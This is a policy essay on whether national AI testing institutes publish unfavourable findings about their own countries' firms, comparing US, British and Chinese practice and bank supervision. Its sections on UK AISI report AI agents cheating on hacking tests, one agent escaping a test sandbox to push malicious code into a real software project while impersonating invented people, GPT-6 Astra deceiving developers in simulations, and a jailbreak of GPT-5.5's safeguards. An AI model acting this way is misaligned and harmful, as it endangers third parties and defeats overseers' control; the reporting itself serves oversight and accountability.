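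American results have continued to appear as comparisons in reports about Chinese models. An appendix to CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 shows that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to build attacks on a browser, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. A high score reveals a dangerous ability, so CAISI did publish an adverse finding about an American firm in 2026. But the finding appeared on page 15 of a report about another company, and CAISI did not explain what the score meant for people an attacker using Mythos might target.

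### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier, and the center would continue testing for the government's own use. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

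The executive order gave other officials a large part in testing. It directed the Treasury secretary, the NSA director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks, to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The Federation of American Scientists notes that the order doesn't publicly define a "covered frontier model". Outsiders therefore can't tell which models the government considers dangerous enough to cover, even if they run their own hacking tests.

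Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The halt may have had as much to do with rivalry between offices as with the firms. Officials also worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The Brennan Center argues in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" undermines trust in its oversight of AI. That general worry is reasonable, but no public evidence connects a company to the instruction to halt, and OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before.

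The story about the halt appeared the day Anthropic launched Fable 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw the model. A public report from the center would have been especially useful that week, because the department and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the model was and outsiders had no neutral account of the tests.

### Two letters and a lawsuit

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argues that open findings help other researchers and, more specifically, that the center's reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Both evaluations he cites are about DeepSeek.

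In an August letter from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the reported block on the center's assessments and to answer by 1 September. Three of the letter's four numbered questions are about Chinese models. Neither Budd nor Khanna asked specifically for the unpublished results on American firms, so the administration could have met most of both requests by publishing more about China. Pressure from Congress may do little to correct an imbalance in what is published if members of both parties mainly want to read about China.

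The voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August is also largely secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Cairncross's office later refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

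Without the framework, a reader cannot tell whether the government has any rule about publishing results. If results on covered models always stayed classified, a reader could infer nothing about a model's safety from the lack of a published result. If officials decided case by case, they might have withheld a result because they disliked it.

### What the halt covered

The halt was partial. The center finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's story. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later, and the item on GLM-5.3 came after that.

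The halt may have applied only to models that companies had shared under testing agreements, which would exempt Chinese models. Alternatively, it may have ended by mid-July, or officials may have been approving reports one at a time. The center has published no report on an American model since then, but that does not favor any of these explanations, because it had published none in the roughly eighteen months before the halt either. The halt therefore did not create the difference between home and foreign firms. It may have stopped particular reports, but nobody has said publicly which ones.

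The center also still publishes work on methods. In late 2026 NIST listed its advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something. On 28 October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks, through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Press reports that the center has stopped publishing its research are therefore too broad. But a foreign hospital about to buy an American model cannot learn from this work on methods what the center found when it tested that model.

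### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released the model. They could not yet download and run it themselves because the weights were not due until the end of the month. They said they ran a selective set of tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, while the estimates for other models drew on many more. UK AISI planned to test the model more fully once the weights were public.

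The institutes called the assessment preliminary and disclosed its limits, including that their simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They evidently thought a quick, incomplete report was better than none. The same reasoning would support quick reports on American models, which were better at hacking.

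The institutes did not name the American models in the assessment. They reported that four unnamed closed models had completed the whole simulated attack, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for Kimi K3. Yet the center had named three American models and given their hacking scores in its GLM-5.2 report six days earlier. UK AISI had also already published results for named models, including GPT-5.5, which completed the same simulated attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Today.

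This does not seem to follow a consistent security rule. Some of the unnamed models may have been newer and had stricter access terms, or one of the companies may have objected. Whatever the reason, a network administrator who read the assessment would learn the name of the weaker Chinese model but not the names of the stronger American ones.

### The end of the censorship results

CAISI has stopped publishing its tests for Chinese propaganda, so it does not publish everything that would hurt China. In December 2025 it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, and with 7 percent when they were in English. The next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, had no such results, and neither did the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

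In the letter, Khanna presents this as part of the center's troubles in summer 2026, but the change came earlier. The V4 Pro report came out without censorship results on 1 May, more than a month before the halt, so the halt cannot be the reason they were missing. The public evidence does not show why the center dropped the test. It may have done so to save money or staff time, or officials may have wanted to avoid annoying Beijing. Whatever the reason, officials gave up an easy source of bad news about Chinese firms, even though the AI Action Plan had called for these tests.

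### Innocent reasons for the imbalance

Some findings are dangerous to publish. Criminals could learn from a detailed account of how a model plans an attack, and UK AISI withheld its biology results on both Claude and o1 in 2024. But a security rule should apply regardless of the developer's nationality, and it should arguably be stricter for open-weight models. Anthropic can repair or withdraw a closed model before anyone reads about its weakness. The center published the weak points of GLM-5.2 even though Z.ai cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

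A good reply to this argument is that an institute that cared only about safety could produce much the same list of reports, because the Chinese models in the table are open-weight and the two American ones are closed. When testers find a weakness in a closed model, they can tell the company, which can then protect all its users at once. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, so a public warning may be the only way to reach the people who run it. Such an institute might therefore publish its findings about open-weight models and deal privately with the makers of closed ones.

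People outside the testing agencies can also check the results even when the details stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the classified standards. These centers already have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers. Their assessments would help catch technical errors but would do less to reassure foreign readers, because the centers work for the same government as the testing agencies.

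Trade secrets are a good reason not to describe a model before its release, but a weaker one afterwards. The Claude report came out four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 report came out thirteen days after o1's. Both companies had seen the findings before they released their models.

The terms of access may explain more. The 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency, but the institute published two reports while those agreements were in force. If the updated terms let a company veto publication, the firms could decide which results about themselves the public sees, without any government suppression. Outsiders cannot check whether companies have such a veto without the full terms.

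Open-weight models are also easier to test, because the center needs nobody's consent. That explains why it can test Chinese models, but not why it publishes so few of its completed tests of American ones.

OpenAI's gpt-oss helps distinguish between these explanations because it is American and open-weight. The center did not need OpenAI's permission to test it, and a public warning about its weaknesses would have been as useful as one about DeepSeek's. The center tested gpt-oss for comparison in both of its 2025 reports on Chinese models, but NIST lists no separate report on it. Neither the terms of access nor the difficulty of testing can explain that absence, although this is only one model and the center may have thought the comparisons were enough.

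The AI Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models readily explains this pattern without assuming a secret order or a timid official. The instruction still leads to selective publication, because whether the center releases a result depends partly on whose model it tested.

### What a reader can infer from silence

Economists have studied what people should conclude when someone who may have information does not disclose it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) identify conditions under which staying silent is as damaging as disclosing the worst possible news.

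Their argument proceeds step by step. Suppose every AI model has a safety grade from 1 to 10, with each grade equally common. A government knows the grades of its home firms' models. It can publish or withhold each grade but cannot lie, and it wants readers to think as highly of each model as possible.

1. If the government never published anything, readers would assume the average grade of 5.5 for every model. It would do better to publish every grade from 6 upwards.
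2. Readers would then realise that silence meant a grade of 5 or less, with an average of 3, so the government would publish the 4s and 5s too.
3. The average for the remaining models would fall to 2, so it would publish the 3s, and after that the 2s.

Only models with a grade of 1 would remain unreported, so readers would assume that any unreported model had earned a 1. By this reasoning, the center's silence would mean that nearly every American model is terrible, which is not believable. The argument fails here because it assumes readers know that the institute has a result and is free to publish it.

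Investors often don't know whether a company's managers have any news. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for one who has no news. A national institute can be in a similar position if it sometimes has a legitimate reason for silence, such as classification or a confidentiality agreement, and readers cannot tell when that reason applies.

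The following table shows the effect when an institute behaves as badly as possible. The chance of a serious flaw in a new model is 30 percent, and the tests always detect it. When there is a legitimate reason to withhold results, the institute publishes nothing. Otherwise it publishes every clean result and hides every adverse one.

| How often a legitimate reason for silence applies | Chance of a serious flaw when the institute is silent |
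|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 10% of cases | 81% |
| 50% of cases | 46% |
| 90% of cases | 32% |

In the last row, the institute hides every flaw it finds, but its silence barely raises a reader's estimate above the original 30 percent. This is why the classified process in Executive Order 14409 matters even if the officials who run it are honest. It gives them a legitimate reason not to disclose what they find about a model's hacking ability. Dishonest officials could use that reason to hide bad news, and honest ones would have trouble proving that they weren't.

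A real institute is unlikely to hide every adverse result, and the American institute did not hide the weakness of Claude's safeguards. In a milder hypothetical case, an institute tests 100 models, 30 of which have a serious flaw, and publishes 60 percent of its clean results and 20 percent of its adverse ones. It would then publish 42 clean results and 6 adverse ones, and nothing about the other 28 sound models and 24 flawed ones. A model with no published result would therefore have a 46 percent chance (24 out of 52) of having a serious flaw.

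The general rule is easier to write with odds. If c is the share of clean results that the institute publishes and a is the share of adverse ones, then

odds of a flaw after silence = original odds × (1 − a) / (1 − c).

In the example, the original odds are 3 to 7 and the fraction is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2, so silence doubles the odds to 6 to 7, which is again 46 percent. The third row of the table gives the same answer because silence there is also twice as likely for a flawed model as for a sound one.

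Silence about a foreign firm's model can instead be evidence that the model has no flaw. If an institute publishes 60 percent of its adverse results about a rival's models and only 20 percent of its clean ones, it withholds 40 percent of the adverse results and 80 percent of the clean ones. Silence then halves the odds of a flaw, and the probability falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent. If the institute behaves this way, a reader who learns that it tested one home model and one foreign model and published nothing about either should worry more about the home model.

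The American record on home firms is closer to a third case, in which the institute publishes almost nothing. If it publishes 6 percent of clean results and 2 percent of adverse ones, it is three times as likely to publish a clean result as an adverse one. Yet the absence of a report raises the chance that a model has a serious flaw only from 30 to 31 percent. A reader abroad can therefore infer very little, good or bad, from the absence of a report on a particular American model. The harm is that the reader never learns whether the model has a serious flaw, even though the center probably already knows.

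People often trust silence too much. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports laboratory experiments in which some participants decided whether to disclose a number to others who had to guess it. The guessers were not suspicious enough when the number was missing. A busy official who finds no warning about an American model may likewise mistakenly take this as a sign that the model is safe.

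Companies can also disclose the center's opinions themselves, as Anthropic did when it quoted the center's praise for Fable's safeguards. If every company were free to quote a favourable opinion, Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning would apply to the companies, and one that never quoted the center would look suspicious. But a company chooses which sentence to quote, and readers don't know whether other companies have permission to do the same.

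Even without publishing more scores, the center could list the released models it has tested, with the date of each test and a broad reason for withholding any result. The list would reveal little to an attacker or a competitor, since the models are already on sale. Readers could then see how often the center publishes its results for home and foreign firms, which they now have to guess from seven reports and a total of "more than 40".

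## Institutes with different stakes: Britain, China and others

The US center has published no separate report on an American model since December 2024. The American record alone cannot show how much of this is due to the government's stake in its AI firms, but other countries offer a rough test. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so they are foreign firms to UK AISI. If a home stake makes institutes lenient, UK AISI should publish more adverse findings about those two companies than the US center does. It should also be more lenient toward Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

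The record since January 2025 fits both predictions.

| Developer | Based in | Adverse findings UK AISI published by name | Adverse findings in a US center report on that developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Several | None |
| OpenAI | United States | Several | None |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, with an American owner | None in a post of its own | None |
| Chinese developers | China | Yes | Yes |

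This is weak evidence on its own, because the two institutes also differ in funding, staff and political instructions. The details in UK AISI's publications help narrow down the causes.

### Britain's stake in the firms it tests

UK AISI developed within a ministry that was also meant to help the technology industry grow. When the institute published its first report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented such evidence as a way to unlock AI's benefits for "growth, better public services and national renewal".

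The British government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, and UK AISI has its own part in the Google DeepMind agreement. According to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the two will share data and ideas and publish research together, starting with ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and with AI's effects on the economy. British testers will therefore be writing papers with employees of a company whose models they test. This probably makes them better testers, but it also means that a dispute with the company could put their joint research at risk.

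Besides its work with DeepMind, UK AISI has done research with Anthropic and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Britain has less at stake in the American firms than the United States does, but it is not neutral towards them.

### From coloured labels to names

When UK AISI published its first results, in May 2024, it identified the five models it had tested only by colour labels and as products of "major labs", according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Reports naming Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed that winter, but anonymity remained common. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted two detailed evaluations of named models, compared with 22 models that the institute had assessed without naming them.

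UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also gives mostly aggregate results. UK AISI explains in a caption that the capability charts follow the best model so far at each date, which shows progress well but is a poor way to compare companies. The report says that testers found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system they examined, and that of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. That could mean ten hours of work instead of 15 minutes. The summary of the findings doesn't identify which model was harder to break, though a hospital choosing between the two would want to know.

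In 2026 the institute began to publish many more evaluations of named models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* appeared within two weeks of Anthropic announcing the model on 7 April. Mythos Preview solved expert-level hacking puzzles 73 percent of the time, whereas no model could complete any of them before April 2025. The testers also had it attack the simulated company network that they later used for Kimi K3. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

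The testers disclosed that they allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and that the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so a richer attacker could expect better results. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, which imitates an industrial plant, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial equipment. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself. Three months later, it and the US center reached almost the same conclusion about the Chinese model Kimi K3. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three.

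These adverse findings probably didn't upset Anthropic much, because the company was itself telling the public that Mythos was too powerful for general release, and a government institute had now confirmed that the model was powerful. Findings about weak safeguards are a better test of whether an institute will publish results that a company dislikes.

UK AISI published a flaw it had found in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute disclosed that it had been unable to verify the final fix.

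In July UK AISI published results on cheating in a hacking test. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the testers checked had tried to break the rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates: 14.1 percent of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Mythos Preview. These are minimum figures, because the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some attempts.

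### An incident during testing

The most embarrassing of the 2026 publications concerned the institute as well as the companies. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. An AI agent meant to attack a simulated network had gone onto the real internet and tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

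UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 17 were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the count is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. The institute also blamed itself for leaving internet access open, turning off the companies' filters, wrongly implying in some instructions that the task had no legitimate solution, and not monitoring the runs live.

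An institute that publishes its own mistakes is somewhat more credible when it reports other people's. But UK AISI's disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because the mistake might well have become public anyway. UK AISI had to tell GitHub, which hosted the software project, and help notify the users involved.

Seven models took part in the test, but the post names only the two that took unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. The other 44 runs, by the five unnamed models, had no unsanctioned actions. If one of the five came from DeepMind, the institute passed up a chance to praise a firm from its own country.

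### What British openness says about American silence

Like the US center, UK AISI needs the companies' consent to test unreleased models. It works on the same closed models, and its results would be just as useful to a criminal. Yet it published unfavorable findings about Anthropic and OpenAI by name several times in one year. Closed weights and sensitive results therefore don't force an institute to stay silent, although the American agreements may be stricter than the British ones.

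The difference in budgets is a better explanation, but it accounts for only part of the pattern. UK AISI has about eight times the regular income, so it can be expected to find and write up more. A small budget doesn't explain why the US center published a 21-page report on GLM-5.2 but not even a two-page one on an American model it had already tested.

Political instructions are the most likely remaining cause. Nobody has reported that British ministers told UK AISI to publish on Chinese models, as the AI Action Plan instructed the American institute to do, or imposed a pause like that of June 2026. The comparison can't show whether the American orders came from a wish to protect home firms, because the government that gave the orders is also the one with a large stake in its firms. With only one institute in each country, any difference between the two countries could be the cause.

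Britain's openness may also reduce its institute's access to models. After the July incident, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing and focus them on higher-risk evaluations, according to CyberScoop. The company had good reason to do so, because its model had been acting against real systems. But if the review narrows UK AISI's access, the institute will find fewer flaws in OpenAI's models. UK AISI still had access in late September, when it published adverse results on GPT-6 Astra.

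### The absence of Gemini

The second prediction was that UK AISI would go easy on Google DeepMind. By late October 2026, seven posts listed on UK AISI's website named a closed American model in their title or summary. Four were about Anthropic's models and three about OpenAI's. None named a version of Gemini, DeepMind's main model, although the institute and DeepMind had by then worked together on model testing for almost three years.

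Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the institute had picked one of the three companies at random for each of the seven posts, the probability of never picking Google would have been (2/3)⁷, or about 6 percent.

But Meta and xAI, which aren't British, are also missing from those titles and summaries, and a wish to protect DeepMind would explain only Gemini's absence. The institute seems to write about few makers of closed models other than Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two may have given it more access or more freedom to publish, since it described its continuing voluntary security work with them in September 2025. Or the institute may tend to write about whichever model is ahead, and Gemini may never have been the best at hacking at the time of a test.

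The little that is known about Google's results does not suggest that the institute is hiding a severe problem. The leaked British result on Gemini Ultra was clean. If the institute has tested the safeguards of any Gemini model, the trends report's statement about vulnerabilities in every system also applies to Google. That would be an adverse finding about a home firm, though not in a form Google's customers could use.

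Other outside testers examined Gemini 3, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode (Google DeepMind, 2025). DeepMind selects these partners itself, so they are no substitute for an institute that can publish against the company's wishes.

Google is a poor test of the theory. DeepMind is in London and its owner is in California, so it is a home firm for both the British and American institutes. Both would be quiet about Gemini if they were protecting their home firms, but also if Google had refused to let anyone publish.

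### Two institutes on the same Chinese models

The comparison is cleaner for Chinese models, because both institutes examined the same ones and neither needed the developers' permission. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking puzzles, a lag of four months. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI also put the lag in hacking at four months, and at about six across all subjects. Its figure for hacking is thus at the low end of the British range, which places the Chinese models closer to the frontier.

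The institutes differ more on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US center estimated that it lagged by about eight months across all subjects, while UK AISI found it five months behind on the puzzles. On the main simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier itself. The choice of subjects alone could explain the difference between five and eight months, since UK AISI tested only hacking.

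UK AISI also admitted that it had probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly, because it made no special effort to find the set-up that suited them best. Its price comparison, on the other hand, was much kinder to China than the American one. One attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The US center's results on price were more mixed because it had compared DeepSeek with the small and cheap GPT-5.4 mini, while the British used the larger Claude models. (DeepSeek also got less far on the network for its $1.19.)

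This agreement between the two institutes' findings is probably the best available evidence that the US center measured Chinese hacking ability fairly. Britain has no firm that competes with Z.ai as directly as OpenAI does, unless one counts DeepMind. But the institutes have had a partnership since 2024 to test jointly, share research and exchange experts. Their governments are also close allies with similar worries about China, so the institutes could share a mistake or a prejudice.

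### The two institutes in the companies' system cards

Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, a long document on its abilities, risks and safeguards. Transformer noted that the summer's cards credited vulnerabilities to UK AISI but none to the US center. But OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, included separate sections on the two institutes' tests of hacking ability.

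The US center may have concentrated on testing what models can do rather than whether their safeguards hold, and so found fewer vulnerabilities that a company could credit to it. That can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic reported that the center's researchers had tested Fable's safeguards.

OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, gives a much fuller account of British work. UK AISI built a simulation based on the kind of behaviour it had just seen in real life. Astra had to solve a hard hacking task on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk.

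Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the testers did not specify whether the internet was off limits. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created fake identities to deceive their developers. When the testers explicitly ruled out the internet, the number fell to two in 500. Astra often asked its user for permission first, but in some cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, which it sometimes recognised as automated. It also often suspected that the environment was a simulation. When the card came out, UK AISI was still investigating whether Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, which would make the result much less alarming. In a separate test, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

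OpenAI deserves credit for publishing all this. But it calls Astra "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol in its overview, and its account of the British results contains no comparison with earlier models. UK AISI published one on 28 September, writing in the summary of its own post that Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations "more frequently than previous OpenAI models". Both statements can be true, because OpenAI relied on different tests. The institute also may not have finished the comparison by 3 September. Still, the public learned of it because UK AISI was free to publish it on its own website.

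### China's testing bodies

China divides this work among several organisations. The most powerful is the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and models to decline at least 95 percent of those they should refuse. The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values".

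Chinese firms face a compulsory check that American and British firms do not, though much of it concerns speech. A model could pass easily and still help someone hack into a foreign hospital's computers. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their scores, so readers abroad can't tell whether a service passed narrowly or comfortably.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology runs AI safety benchmarks and belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose job is to build up the industry the academy measures. The US center has the same kind of conflict as part of the Commerce Department, and the academy's deserves the same suspicion. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links the academy with universities and laboratories. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*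 (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association mainly as China's voice in international discussions.

The state's interest in good news has also become easier to measure in money. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion. By 17 July the company was worth $65 billion, according to CAISI, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. An official report that GLM-5.2 was dangerous could cost many shareholders money.

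However, Chinese authorities do publicly criticise the country's AI companies by name. In May 2025 a cybersecurity centre attached to the police ministry listed apps that had collected personal data improperly, including Moonshot's Kimi and the chatbot from Zhipu (now Z.ai). The criticism concerned privacy, not hacking or weapons.

The closest Chinese equivalent to a UK AISI report is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The laboratory tested Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, alongside American ones and sorted all the results into the same green, yellow and red zones. No model reached red in any area. Most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, and the laboratory could not rule out yellow for most of them in biology and chemistry. It therefore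 reported some concern about models from its own country. But its impartiality is open to question because it set the boundaries between the zones itself and develops its own models, which makes the companies it tests its competitors.

Foreigners can check Chinese results more easily than American ones because the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight. An institute in Tokyo or Nairobi could download DeepSeek's model, repeat a Chinese test and calculate the Chinese institute's leniency rate directly. Only people given access by the company could make that comparison for an unreleased American model.

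### France, South Korea and Singapore

France has a more direct stake in its leading developer than Britain or the United States has in theirs. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, owns shares in Mistral. The French institute, INESIA, works under the prime minister's security secretariat and a directorate of the economy ministry, and that ministry also has an interest in Mistral's success.

South Korea's AI safety institute is part of a government research institute under the science ministry. In August 2025 the same ministry chose five teams, led by companies such as LG and Naver, to build national AI models with public support. A harsh report on one of those models would also reflect badly on the ministry for choosing the team that built it.

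Singapore has no frontier developer, so its institute is a useful comparison. In 2025 it coordinated joint testing of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages by members of the international network, including France, South Korea and Britain. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. French testers therefore helped test a French model, and British testers a Google model, in a published exercise coordinated by a third country.

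The exercise was meant to improve testing methods and used open-weight models that were already on the market, so it is little evidence of how France would handle a serious flaw in an unreleased Mistral model. The same approach could still be used to test Gemini, since Singapore has less reason than Britain or the United States to be lenient with Google. But Singapore also has less to offer Google in return for early access, and companies can refuse to provide it.

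## Measured favouritism in bank supervision, credit ratings, cars and aircraft

Outsiders cannot yet measure how lenient an AI institute is towards its own country's firms, but older fields have better records. Home and outside examiners have long assessed the same banks, governments, cars and aircraft, and in some cases researchers have measured how much their judgments differed.

A gap between the two does not prove favouritism, which here means that an examiner looks less hard or reports less because of whose product it is. The home examiner may have too few people, too little skill or outdated methods. Money and training can fix those problems but not favouritism, and a well-funded but biased examiner could even write a more convincing clean report. Those problems should also affect home and foreign firms about equally, whereas a biased examiner should be most lenient when the truth would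 do the most damage at home.

### State and federal examiners in American banks

The best evidence comes from American banks with a state charter. After a 1994 law, state and federal supervisors took turns examining most of these banks, with an examination every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The federal examiner is the Federal Reserve for banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. State and federal examiners apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in grave trouble). The rating is called CAMELS after its six parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and stop it from merging or opening branches.

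Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare state and federal supervisors from 1996 to 2010. Banks can choose their charter, and a weak bank may pick the supervisor it expects to be more lenient, so a simple comparison of state and federal ratings would be misleading. Under the rotation, the schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank next. Over many examinations, a bank should be in poor shape as often in state years as in federal years, so a lasting difference in ratings must come from the examiners.

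| Downgrades | By federal supervisors | By state supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve members | 73% | 27% |
| Other state-chartered banks | 60% | 40% |
| All banks | 62% | 38% |
| All banks, downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |

State supervisors were also more likely to raise ratings, so a typical bank's rating got worse after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The gap appeared in all six parts of the rating and was widest for management, where the examiner has the most discretion.

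These shares allow a very rough estimate of the state supervisors' leniency rate. If both sides did the same number of examinations and every federal downgrade was deserved, state supervisors issued 38 downgrades for every 62 they should have issued, a shortfall of 39 percent. For downgrades to 3 or worse, the shortfall was 55 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because one disagreement about a bank can count several times. Each time a state supervisor raises the bank's rating, the next federal examiner can lower it again.

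To test whether the federal examiners had been too harsh, Agarwal and colleagues checked what happened to the banks later. Banks that federal examiners had rated worse than state examiners did were more likely to end up in severe distress, and an increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the two ratings raised the likelihood by 40 percent. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government's bailout money. Federal toughness did not seem to reduce lending. These results suggest that the federal examiners were more often right, but they don't prove that leniency caused the failures, because lenient supervisors were not assigned to states at random.

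The reasons for the leniency were mixed. State supervisors were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap by about 50 percent, and a comparable fall in house price growth widened it by about 20 percent. This looks like favouritism towards the local economy, because higher unemployment doesn't make examiners less skilled. But some of the leniency could still be due to incapacity, if a recession gave a small office more troubled banks than it could handle.

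There was also clearer evidence that state supervisors lacked capacity. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, came closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank and the budget per dollar of supervised assets made no clear difference.

The gap between the supervisors is better established than its causes. Agarwal and colleagues found that measures of corruption in a state did not predict lenient supervision. States whose examiners often left for jobs in finance were stricter than others, the opposite of what critics of the revolving door would expect. They took this to mean that those states had better examiners. But in an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had written that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. The state supervisors' association, CSBS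 (2012), sent them comments on that version.

The study shows little about banks already in trouble or very large banks, because the rotation covered only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, and the Federal Reserve members in the sample all had less than $10 billion in assets. Banks also seem to have tidied their accounts in the two quarters before a federal visit, so the study may understate the difference between the examiners.

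Bank supervisors who fail to act usually know about the problem. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that American supervisors anticipated most bank failures with high accuracy. Supervisors varied in how firmly they responded, and during the global financial crisis, stricter supervision made banks admit more losses and led to faster closures.

### European banks before and after central supervision

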